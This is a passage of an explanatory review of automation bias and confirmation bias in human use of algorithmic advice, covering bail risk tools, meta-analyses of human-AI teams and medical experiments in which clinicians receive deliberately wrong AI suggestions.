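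Imai and colleagues propose a way to evaluate decisions without identifying each person's group. Policymakers first put values on the possible results, such as how bad a rearrest is, how bad it is to impose bail, and how much worse bail is when the defendant would have behaved anyway. With some restrictions on how those values combine, researchers can then estimate the average value of a way of deciding, such as judges alone or judges with a risk tool. Researchers must also know everything about a case that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. That is a lot to assume when judges meet defendants in person, but it was more plausible in the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues use, where judges worked from paper files.

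A triage score would estimate a person's chance of belonging to each group. Imai and colleagues propose the framework but do not build such a score for any court. Even with a good score, the judge would still face a moral choice, such as whether to require bail from 100 people if doing so would prevent ten crimes and needlessly burden sixty people. Risk tools often hide this choice in the cut-off between "medium" and "high".

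### When departing from a recommendation is costly

Unlike a prediction, a recommendation proposes a decision to the judge. It can inform her, but it can also change what happens to her if she is wrong. If she releases a man whom the algorithm recommended jailing, and he commits a robbery, reporters will ask why she ignored the algorithm. Without the recommendation, people might have blamed bad luck for the same outcome.

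McLaughlin and Spiess put this into a simple model. Suppose that jailing a defendant who would not have committed a crime does 1 unit of harm to society, and releasing one who commits a crime does 3. If *p* is the chance that a defendant would commit a crime, releasing him does 3*p* units of harm on average, and jailing him does 1 − *p*. The judge should release him when 3*p* is smaller than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is below 25 per cent.

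Now the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge expects to pay a personal penalty of 2 if she releases him and he reoffends. To her, releasing him now costs 5*p*, so she does it only when *p* is below one in six, or about 17 per cent. In general, if *j* is the cost of jailing someone needlessly, *k* the cost of a crime by someone she released, and Δ her extra penalty for contradicting the algorithm, the cut-off is

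*j* / (*j* + *k* + Δ).

Suppose the judge first thinks the man has a 15 per cent chance of reoffending, and the recommendation leads her to raise her estimate to 20 per cent. That is a sensible use of information, and the new estimate is still below the 25 per cent cut-off implied by the harms to society. But it is above her own new cut-off of 17 per cent, so she jails him.

The judge in this example follows the algorithm because she doesn't want to be blamed, not because she overestimates it. She may know exactly how often it fails. Her decision looks like automation bias from the outside, but training her on the algorithm's errors would do little to change it. Changing how the court treats judges who override the algorithm might do more. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same pattern can arise without an outside penalty, if people treat the recommended action as a reference point and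 feel losses relative to it more keenly than gains.

A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If the judge jails someone against the algorithm's advice and later learns that he would have behaved, she may face criticism too, so her cut-off for jailing rises. Whichever the algorithm recommends, the penalty matters most in uncertain cases. A judge who is sure of the right decision doesn't expect to be blamed, but if she could easily be wrong either way, following the algorithm at least gives her an excuse.

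McLaughlin and Spiess use an artificial example to show how a judge's fear of contradicting an algorithm can cancel the benefit of its recommendation. The judge and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will reoffend if the two add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above one half. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a judge who has only her own number is wrong 25 per cent of the time. With the recommendation, and no fear of contradicting it, she is wrong 12.5 per cent of the time. If fear makes her always follow it, she is wrong 25 per cent of the time again, because she has stopped using her own number. When the judge knows more than the algorithm, always following it can be worse than having no recommendation.

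So the best recommendation may differ from the decision the algorithm would make alone. If judges are too reluctant to override advice to jail, McLaughlin and Spiess would generally have the algorithm give that advice less often. They also suggest a "don't know" option for uncertain cases, which would leave the judge free to use what she knows. An online experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) supports the general idea. Participants did better with recommendations designed to complement their own information than with ones designed to automate the decision.

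The argument depends on two simplifications. The model assumes that jail always prevents the crime, which excludes backlash and hopeless cases. It also assumes that the judge weighs evidence perfectly apart from her fear of blame, so any extra pressure to follow the algorithm makes her decisions worse or leaves them unchanged. Real judges may put too much faith in a defendant's manner in court, in which case some pressure to follow a good algorithm could improve their decisions. Albright has studied empirically how much judges respond to a recommendation itself in bail decisions.

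### How people with AI compare with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks and scoring systems varied, so the paper converted differences in performance into standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread.

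On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In the X-ray example, too, the doctor with the program beat the doctor alone but not the program alone.

The right comparison depends on the choices available. A court cannot let an algorithm sentence people by itself, so it mainly needs to know whether judges do better with the tool than without it. A hospital that could legally let software clear some X-rays without a doctor also needs to know whether adding a doctor improves on the software alone. Comparing the human and AI together with whichever did better alone is slightly harsh, because researchers pick the better one after seeing the results, and in some cases it did better by chance.

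Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Arithmetic may also be part of the explanation. A more accurate model leaves a doctor fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reject. Suppose she accepts 96 per cent of the model's correct answers, however accurate it is. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, she can beat it by catching about 9 per cent of its mistakes. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, she has to catch more than 36 per cent of them, and at 95 per cent, more than 76 per cent. Above about 96 per cent accuracy, she cannot beat the model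 even if she catches every mistake.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people used an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to let it decide. They must have rejected at least one in twenty of its correct answers. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so the combination did better than either alone. To reach 90 per cent, they had to correct at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes.

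The result also depended on the task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in most diagnosis and bail decisions, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. They did better by 0.19 when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but with only 34 such results, this gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

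These averages do not show how often a combination beats both the human and the AI. Results differed widely between experiments, and the bird task shows that large gains are possible. The experiments may also be unlike real workplaces, since researchers chose the tasks and many participants were students or online workers. Most studies used a single overall measure such as accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a less accurate human may be worth keeping in the process if she catches the rare mistakes that do the most damage.

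Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they report a similar pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. As of October 2026, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced that shortfall to 0.20. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

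AI agents did most of the work for the update, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people working alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. There is much less evidence for the shortfall against the AI alone than for the benefit, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI by itself. The other 91 per cent can show whether the AI helped people, but not whether people using it did better than the AI would have alone.

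## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

Whether a program helps a doctor depends partly on *w*, the doctor's accuracy on cases the program gets wrong, which is hard to measure in a working hospital. If a program misreads one X-ray in twenty, a researcher needs about 600 X-rays to collect thirty mistakes, and someone has to work out which readings were wrong. Many researchers therefore take cases with known answers, attach wrong advice to some of them, and count how many of those the doctors still get right.

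The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose doctors read 70 per cent of a set of X-rays correctly without help, 85 per cent with correct advice and 50 per cent with wrong advice. Researchers who compare wrong advice with correct advice will report a drop of 35 percentage points. But wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 20 points compared with no advice. The other 15 points are the benefit of correct advice, which doctors working without AI would not have had. To separate the two, researchers need either a group that gets no advice or unaided readings by the same doctors at another time, and some of the best-known experiments have neither.

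### Early reviews and prescribing software

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies of over-reliance on automation, with a focus on health care. Most of the research showed that decision support improved performance overall, but researchers often overlooked the new errors it introduced. Goddard and colleagues pooled four studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice.

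That is a relative increase. If doctors working alone made mistakes in 20 of 100 cases, wrong advice on all 100 would raise the number to about 25.

Aviation researchers had mostly linked over-reliance to doing several things at once, as Skitka's students did with their joystick and gauges. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that it also occurred when people had a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to check. A pilot can check a warning by glancing at another gauge, but a doctor who wants to check a computer's reading of a heart trace has to read the trace herself. Lyell and Coiera also found that researchers reported automation bias in very different ways, and that few had tested whether it was statistically significant against a control. (Some later papers credit them with the figure of 26 per cent, but it comes from Goddard's review.)

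Lyell then ran an experiment with such a control, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). He and his colleagues asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. The software gave correct warnings in some scenarios, was wrong in others, and gave no decision support in the rest. The students made both omission and commission errors. Neither interruptions nor more complex cases increased these errors, though the researchers had expected both to. Correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors.

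Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi later found that participants with decision support did less to verify that a prescription was safe. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. This is consistent with people relying on the software instead of checking for themselves, but it doesn't prove it, since a student who knows less about drugs might both check less and make more mistakes.

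### Radiologists reading scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a category presented as an AI system's suggestion, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, and twelve of the remaining forty were wrong.

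| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist got only two or three of the twelve wrongly labelled mammograms right, while a very experienced one got five or six. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. Dratsch said his team had expected wrong suggestions to influence radiologists but was surprised that even the highly experienced ones were affected.

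Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the drop from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent does not show how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy. The radiologists' unaided accuracy was probably between the two figures if the twelve mammograms with wrong suggestions were about as hard as the others, but it could have been closer to the lower figure if they were harder. The direction of the mistakes does suggest that the advice contributed to them. On the researchers' measure of how strongly readers followed suggestions that were too high, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. Following such a suggestion could lead to a needless biopsy.

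The formula from the previous section roughly estimates each group's overall accuracy. The suggestions were right for 70 per cent of the last forty mammograms. Inexperienced readers would have been right on about 62 per cent of these mammograms (0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8), so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. Very experienced readers would have been right on about 71 per cent, only slightly more than the suggestions.

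*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) is much smaller but has the comparison that the mammogram experiment lacks. Nine readers looked at 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI and once without, and rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst. In some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, for example at a harmless quirk in the shape of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with the false alarm on the screen. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

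In this experiment, the false alarms clearly changed the inexperienced readers' judgments. But a reader who moves from "unremarkable" to a slight suspicion has not diagnosed an aneurysm, and it is sensible to look again at something a program has marked. There were also so few readers that one who was easily swayed could have produced much of the effect in a group.

The problem is different when the program misses a cancer, because it gives the radiologist nothing to look at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Readers also fixed their eyes on those cases less often and for less time. Skitka left open whether people fail to look or look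 and believe the machine anyway. In this experiment, at least some of the problem was that they didn't look long enough.

### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

Doctors also follow bad advice from other doctors. In 2021 Gaube and colleagues tested whether advice influences clinicians more when they think it comes from a machine, by changing only the label on the advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told clinicians that some of it came from an AI. Clinicians were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no difference.

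If that result holds generally, much of what these experiments call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice, or anchoring on the first answer clinicians see. Wrong advice does the same harm either way, but the remedy might differ, because teaching doctors that computers make mistakes would do little for a doctor who would have followed a colleague into the same error. One experiment with a single written opinion per case cannot settle this, though. Roy and colleagues also mention research by Madhavan and Wiegmann, in which people penalised a machine expert more heavily than a human one for the same rate of errors. So whether the advice is labelled as coming from a machine or a person may matter more once people have seen the adviser make mistakes.

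According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy in a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A systematically biased model is wrong in a consistent way. It might, for example, report pneumonia far too often in very old patients and do well on everyone else. A doctor who noticed this pattern could learn to distrust the model for those patients only, which she could not do if the errors were random.

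These experiments used simulated or older systems. Dratsch's team chose the AI's suggestions, people wrote the advice that Gaube's team attributed to an AI, and the studies in Goddard's review date from 2011 or earlier. Researchers need exact control over which cases come with wrong advice, and a simulation gives them that. But they can't use it to measure how convincing a current system's mistakes are, and a language model can support a wrong diagnosis with several paragraphs of fluent reasoning.

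### Doctors who consult a language model

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians with a language model in 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises the trial. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through up to six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to get either suggestions without errors or suggestions into which they had inserted serious clinical mistakes. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group a physician belonged to.

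About 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Making the advice optional brings the trial closer to real practice but reduces the average effect, because physicians who never opened ChatGPT could not be misled by it. For example, a 7-point gap between the groups would imply a gap of about 10 points among those who used it.

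The trial shows that a course in AI literacy does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it, or whether doctors did worse with a flawed ChatGPT than they would have without ChatGPT, because both groups had access to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes evidence from simulated reading experiments, and from trials that lack the necessary comparison, as a signal to investigate, not a demonstrated effect. That seems right for both the ChatGPT trial and the mammogram experiment, even though the differences they found were statistically significant.

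### Pathologists who answer twice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recorded each person's judgement before showing them any advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI program's estimate in front of them. They judged half of the images under time pressure.

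The program improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right without help switched to a wrong answer after seeing the program's inaccurate estimate. Researchers call this accepting a negative consultation, and Goddard and colleagues had recommended using it to measure automation bias. Their review found rates of 6 to 11 per cent in other medical specialties. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

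The 7 per cent may be slightly too high because people who estimate the same thing twice, two weeks apart, rarely give the same answer. Some correct estimates would have become wrong without any AI. A group that answered twice without advice would have shown how many.

Rosbach and colleagues also wanted to know how far the program's estimate pulled the experts towards it. A common measure for this is the weight of advice. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight is

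(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent tumour cells, sees the program's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, she has given the advice a weight of one half. A weight of zero would mean she ignored it, and one would mean she adopted it completely. People give advice a weight of about 0.3 across many kinds of tasks, but general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk gave it about 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the program's estimates influenced the final estimates nearly as much as the experts' first estimates did.

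They describe this as anchoring, but it could equally be good judgement, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better answer than either of them. An expert who always moved halfway towards the program's estimate would be led astray whenever she had been right and the program was badly wrong, but she would still do better over the whole set of images. The reversals show that advice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but the overall improvement suggests that the experts were right to take the advice seriously.

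### Trusting advice less and accepting it anyway

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) compared what clinicians said about trusting AI advice with what they did. Each of the 59 nurses and 9 physicians saw 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated it on a seven-point scale for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it, and then learned whether it had been correct. They gained ten points for a right decision and lost ten for a wrong one.

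Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones, so they had some sense that something was wrong. They still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half. They also rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones, or 16 per cent.

One reason may be that participants could only accept or reject a diagnosis. A nurse with a vague doubt would normally look something up or ask a doctor, and neither was possible here. If she had no better diagnosis in mind, she might accept one she half believed. The researchers also warn that this was a pilot. They recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify that the participants were nurses or doctors. They counted the 50 cases in which the software recorded no decision as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may be a little higher.

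Overall, participants made the right decision in 942 of 1,428 cases, or 66 per cent, while the AI was right in only 48 per cent. But if they had rejected advice from a good AI at the same rates, they would have been less accurate than the AI. If the AI had been right 95 per cent of the time and participants had still rejected 16 per cent of its correct recommendations and half of its wrong ones, they would have been right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if they had accepted every recommendation.

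### Good advice that goes unused

Experiments with planted errors are designed to detect over-reliance, but the same people may be ignoring good advice in other cases. In one simulated diagnosis experiment, 223 health professionals received correct advice, wrong advice or none. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level, while correct advice raised the probability of a right decision tenfold. A tenfold rise in probability is possible only if people are right at most 10 per cent of the time without help, so the figure probably refers to odds. If so, a professional with an even chance of being right alone would have odds of 10:1 with correct advice, or a 91 per cent chance.

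Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 made doctors better at diagnosis, without planting any errors. In a randomised trial in late 2023, doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use GPT-4 alongside the reference sources doctors normally use, and the other had only the reference sources.

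The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Over-reliance cannot explain why the doctors gained so little from it, since they would have scored far higher by copying its best answers. Some may have dismissed its suggestions when they disagreed, and some may have asked it narrow questions, as they would a search engine, and never seen its best answers.

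Sánchez describes this as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but Bokov and colleagues list a later one, by Everett and colleagues (2026), in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses. Bokov and colleagues also report that Goh's team ran a second trial, in 2025, on how to manage patients after a diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher in that trial than doctors without it, but took longer. The effect of AI seems to depend on both the model and the task, and a finding from late 2023 may not hold for doctors who have since spent years using such models.

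### Whether experience protects

In both radiology experiments, the most experienced readers were the hardest to mislead. Among the pathologists in Rosbach's study, experience and confidence in their own unaided estimates both reduced reliance on the program. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dreiseitl and Binder, which found that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when decision support contradicted it.

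Novices who follow wrong advice more often than specialists are not necessarily more biased. Suppose a program is right 85 per cent of the time. A trainee who is right 60 per cent of the time should defer to it in most disagreements, while a specialist who is right 95 per cent of the time should usually keep her own answer. If both do this, the trainee will follow more wrong advice than the specialist but will also gain more from the program. Experience helps mainly because it gives a doctor a good answer of her own to compare with the program's.

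Some evidence suggests the opposite. Povyakalo and colleagues studied computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They found that it raised the share of cancers detected by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from harmless findings, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. Roy and colleagues take this as a warning against averaging over all readers, because a hospital that looked only at its overall detection rate could miss the harm to its best readers. The figures compare readers by skill rather than years of work, though people usually assume that the two go together.

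Experience of medicine may also affect reliance differently from experience of a tool. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, drawing on Goddard's review, describes evidence that people rely less on technology as they become more confident in their own decisions. It also describes evidence that growing familiarity with a technology can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information. A surgeon who has practised for thirty years and used a reliable program for three may be subject to both effects. The experiments can't show which is stronger, because nobody in them used the tool long enough to get used to it.

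### From the experiment to the clinic

The systems in these experiments had very high error rates. Dratsch's was wrong on 30 per cent of the last forty mammograms and Choudhury's on 52 per cent of cases, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that failed so often. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would read 60 per cent of mammograms correctly without help, 80 per cent with a correct suggestion and 20 per cent with a wrong one. The 80 and 20 per cent figures are close to Dratsch's, and the 60 per cent is a guess.

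| Out of 1,000 mammograms | 30% of suggestions wrong | 5% of suggestions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extra correct readings thanks to right suggestions | 140 | 190 |
| Correct readings lost to wrong suggestions | 120 | 20 |
| Net gain | 20 | 170 |

So a tool can be very useful even if radiologists are much less accurate when its suggestions are wrong. They may catch fewer errors when errors are rare, but even if they caught none of the errors in the second column, they would lose 30 correct readings instead of 20, and the net gain would still be 160. The calculation treats all mistakes alike, but a hospital would have to give a missed cancer more weight than a false alarm.

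Researchers may also plant errors in cases where a real program would rarely make them. A real program tends to fail on blurred or unusual images, which doctors find hard too, but a researcher can attach a wrong label to a clear image. Doctors would probably have read that image correctly alone, so the wrong label can lower their accuracy more, but they are also more likely to notice that it is wrong. Researchers need unaided readings of the same images to tell which effect is larger.

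Doctors treating patients also have more ways to discover a mistake. They can examine the patient again, order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day to see whether the treatment works. They have more reason to try, because a real person could be hurt. But they are often in a hurry, and in Rosbach's experiment time pressure made people rely on the program more. They may also worry about having to explain why they ignored it, as the judges in McLaughlin and Spiess's model do. An experiment with written cases removes all of these influences, so it could overstate or understate the effect of wrong advice.

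Doctors in practice also have more time to learn a tool's faults than participants in an experiment. Choudhury's participants found out after every case whether the advice had been right, and their trust in the AI fell only slightly over the 21 cases. A doctor may use a tool for years, but she often gets no feedback. If she accepts a wrong reading and the patient recovers or moves to another hospital, she may never learn of the error.

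There is some evidence that clinicians also accept wrong advice about real patients. Computers have read electrocardiograms (heart traces) for decades, and they sometimes wrongly report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. In a study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of such cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots in 10 per cent. Some of those clinicians might have misread the trace even without the computer's reading.

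## Experiments on confirmation bias and the selective use of advice

To tell confirmation bias from automation bias, researchers record a person's own view first, then show advice that agrees or disagrees with it. But people who have just committed themselves to a diagnosis may stick to it to be consistent, which is easily mistaken for confirmation bias. Researchers can wait a few weeks before showing the advice, but by then some participants will have changed their minds for other reasons. If everyone sees the same advice, agreement also depends on skill, because better diagnosticians are more likely to agree with correct advice. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the advice at random after each participant has answered.

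### Psychologists and triage advice

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied triage in mental health care, where practitioners decide what kind of help a patient needs and how urgently. The participants were mental health professionals and psychology students who knew the procedures. Each read about a patient and saw assessments and triage advice from a mock AI system, and different groups saw different versions. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept recommendations that agreed with their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed greater expertise were more sceptical when the AI's advice differed from their own judgement.

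Bashkirova and Krpan conclude that practitioners show confirmation bias rather than unwavering trust in AI. But a psychologist who thinks a patient is severely depressed can hardly reject a matching recommendation without contradicting herself, so her acceptance shows little about how she weighs evidence. Her response to advice that contradicts her is more informative, though whether she is wrong to reject it depends on whether she or the AI is right more often. The self-described experts may have been overconfident, or they may have been more accurate than the AI.

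Health Education England, which was responsible for training NHS staff, uses separate terms for the two halves of this behaviour in its guidance on AI. It defines confirmation bias as uncritically accepting AI output that agrees with a clinician's intuition, and "rejection bias" as dismissing, without due consideration, output that contradicts it. Both definitions depend on whether the clinician thought about the advice, which is hard to tell from a record of what she accepted.

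Agreement with an AI can also change how confident a clinician is without changing what she does. In interviews described in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians talked through treatment decisions while looking at several kinds of AI output. When they agreed with the AI, the most common reason was that it matched a plan they already had. One had decided against giving a patient fluids, then saw that most clinicians had made the same choice in similar cases, and said this gave "a little reassurance". Less often, clinicians had no plan of their own and adopted the AI's. Many others agreed with the AI but said it had not influenced them, and the researchers did not count these responses as confirmation.

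Reassurance is harmless if a doctor's plan is right, but if the plan is wrong, her added confidence may make her less likely to order another test or ask a colleague. An experiment that records only her diagnosis will miss this effect.

### Pathologists who made the same mistake as the program

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied what happens when a person and a program make similar mistakes. The data apparently come from the experiment that the team later used to study automation bias, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In that experiment, 28 experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated percentages of tumour cells alone and then with a program's help. The researchers used a real program instead of inventing its errors. It detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made many mistakes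 in some of the others.

The researchers focused on final estimates that were wrong by more than five percentage points. They first examined cases in which the expert's first estimate, the program's estimate and the expert's final estimate all erred in the same direction. For each extra point between the expert's first estimate and the program's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the program's. Experts' final estimates were therefore closest to the program's when their first estimates were already close to it.

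As the researchers recognised, this does not by itself show confirmation bias. Suppose a pathologist always moves a fixed share *s* of the way from her own estimate to the program's. If the two are *D* points apart, she ends up

(1 − *s*) × *D*

points from the program. With *s* = 0.39, that distance grows by 0.61 points for each extra point of *D*, which is the pattern the researchers found. Yet she gives close and distant advice exactly the same weight.

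They therefore estimated the weights separately for close and distant advice, using cases where the expert's first estimate was also off by more than five points.

| | Program within 15 points of first estimate | Program more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the program's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
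| Reliance, from 0 (ignored the program) to 1 (adopted its estimate) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Experts gave the program's estimate more weight than their own first estimate when the two were close, and slightly less when they were far apart. They were also more confident when the estimates were close, although every final estimate in the table was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues take this as evidence of confirmation bias.

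The researchers' selection of cases may explain some of the difference. Suppose 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, an expert first says 70 and the program says 42. If she adopts the program's estimate, she is wrong by only two points and the case drops out of the analysis. If she stays near 70, the case remains. The group with distant advice therefore excludes some experts who accepted good advice that contradicted them, which makes experts in general look more stubborn than they were. This could not happen in the group with close advice, because the researchers kept only cases in which the program was also wrong, so an expert who adopted its estimate was still wrong and stayed in the analysis.

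The experts judged half of the images against a ten-second timer, with each image blurring after 7.5 seconds. The researchers expected the time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, citing Ask and Granhag's finding that criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on their existing beliefs. But the link between agreement and following the program was weaker with the timer (slope 0.56) than without it (0.65).

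In the simple model above, these slopes mean that experts moved 35 per cent of the way towards the program's answer without the timer and 44 per cent with it. Average reliance on the program across all the images, correct answers included, also rose from 0.49 to 0.55. So the experts may have been just as biased as before towards advice that agreed with them, but followed the program more overall. Rosbach and colleagues similarly suggest that automation bias dominates when time is short. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure in a laboratory, where pathologists worry about the number of specimens still waiting.

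### What false confirmation costs

Rosenbacke calls an error "false confirmation" when an AI's wrong advice reinforces a person's wrong judgement. In her study, as Rosbach and colleagues describe it, medical professionals assessed the risk that ear infections would recur. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

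Most of those physicians would probably have given the same wrong answer without the AI, because they had made the mistake before they saw its advice. The program failed to correct them, but a hospital that removed it would still have nearly all of those errors. False confirmation does extra harm only if a doctor would otherwise have had second thoughts. To measure that harm, researchers would need a comparison group that reconsidered its diagnoses without any advice.

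Explanations may encourage false confirmation if people look to them for support. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Wysocki and others in which participants decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. The participants used the AI's explanations to justify their first decision but did not change it when the explanations contradicted it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) discusses a related problem. People who can adjust a system's settings may come to trust it too much because they mistake its output for their own knowledge. For example, a doctor who has chosen which test results the system should consider may feel that its answer is partly hers.

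### When agreement is a good reason for trust

People who trust agreeable advice more are not necessarily biased. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two diagnoses. She is right in 70 of 100 cases and a program is right in 80. If they make their mistakes independently, both will be right in 56 cases (0.7 × 0.8 × 100) and both wrong in 6. They agree in 62 cases, and the program is right in 56 of those, or 90 per cent. They disagree in the other 38, and the program is right in only 24 of those, or 63 per cent. An unbiased doctor should therefore trust the program much more when it agrees with her.

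But doctors and programs often find the same cases hard. Suppose each is right as often as before, but 15 of the program's 20 mistakes are now on cases the doctor also gets wrong.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the doctor right | 14 | 5 |
| Only the program right | 24 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |
| Program right when they agree | 90% | 81% |
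| Program right when they disagree | 63% | 75% |

If the doctor and the program tend to make the same mistakes, the program is right 81 per cent of the time when they agree, barely more than its overall 80 per cent, so their agreement is almost no reason to trust it more. A hospital that asked for a second look only when they disagreed would miss 15 mistakes, instead of the 6 it would miss if their mistakes were independent.

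A program trained on doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes, and users may find these mistakes the easiest to believe. Rosbach and colleagues mention a study in which people agreed more with an AI whose errors were human-like than with an equally accurate AI whose errors were not. Under the odds model of confirmation, the same point applies to a risk score calculated from a file that the judge has already read.

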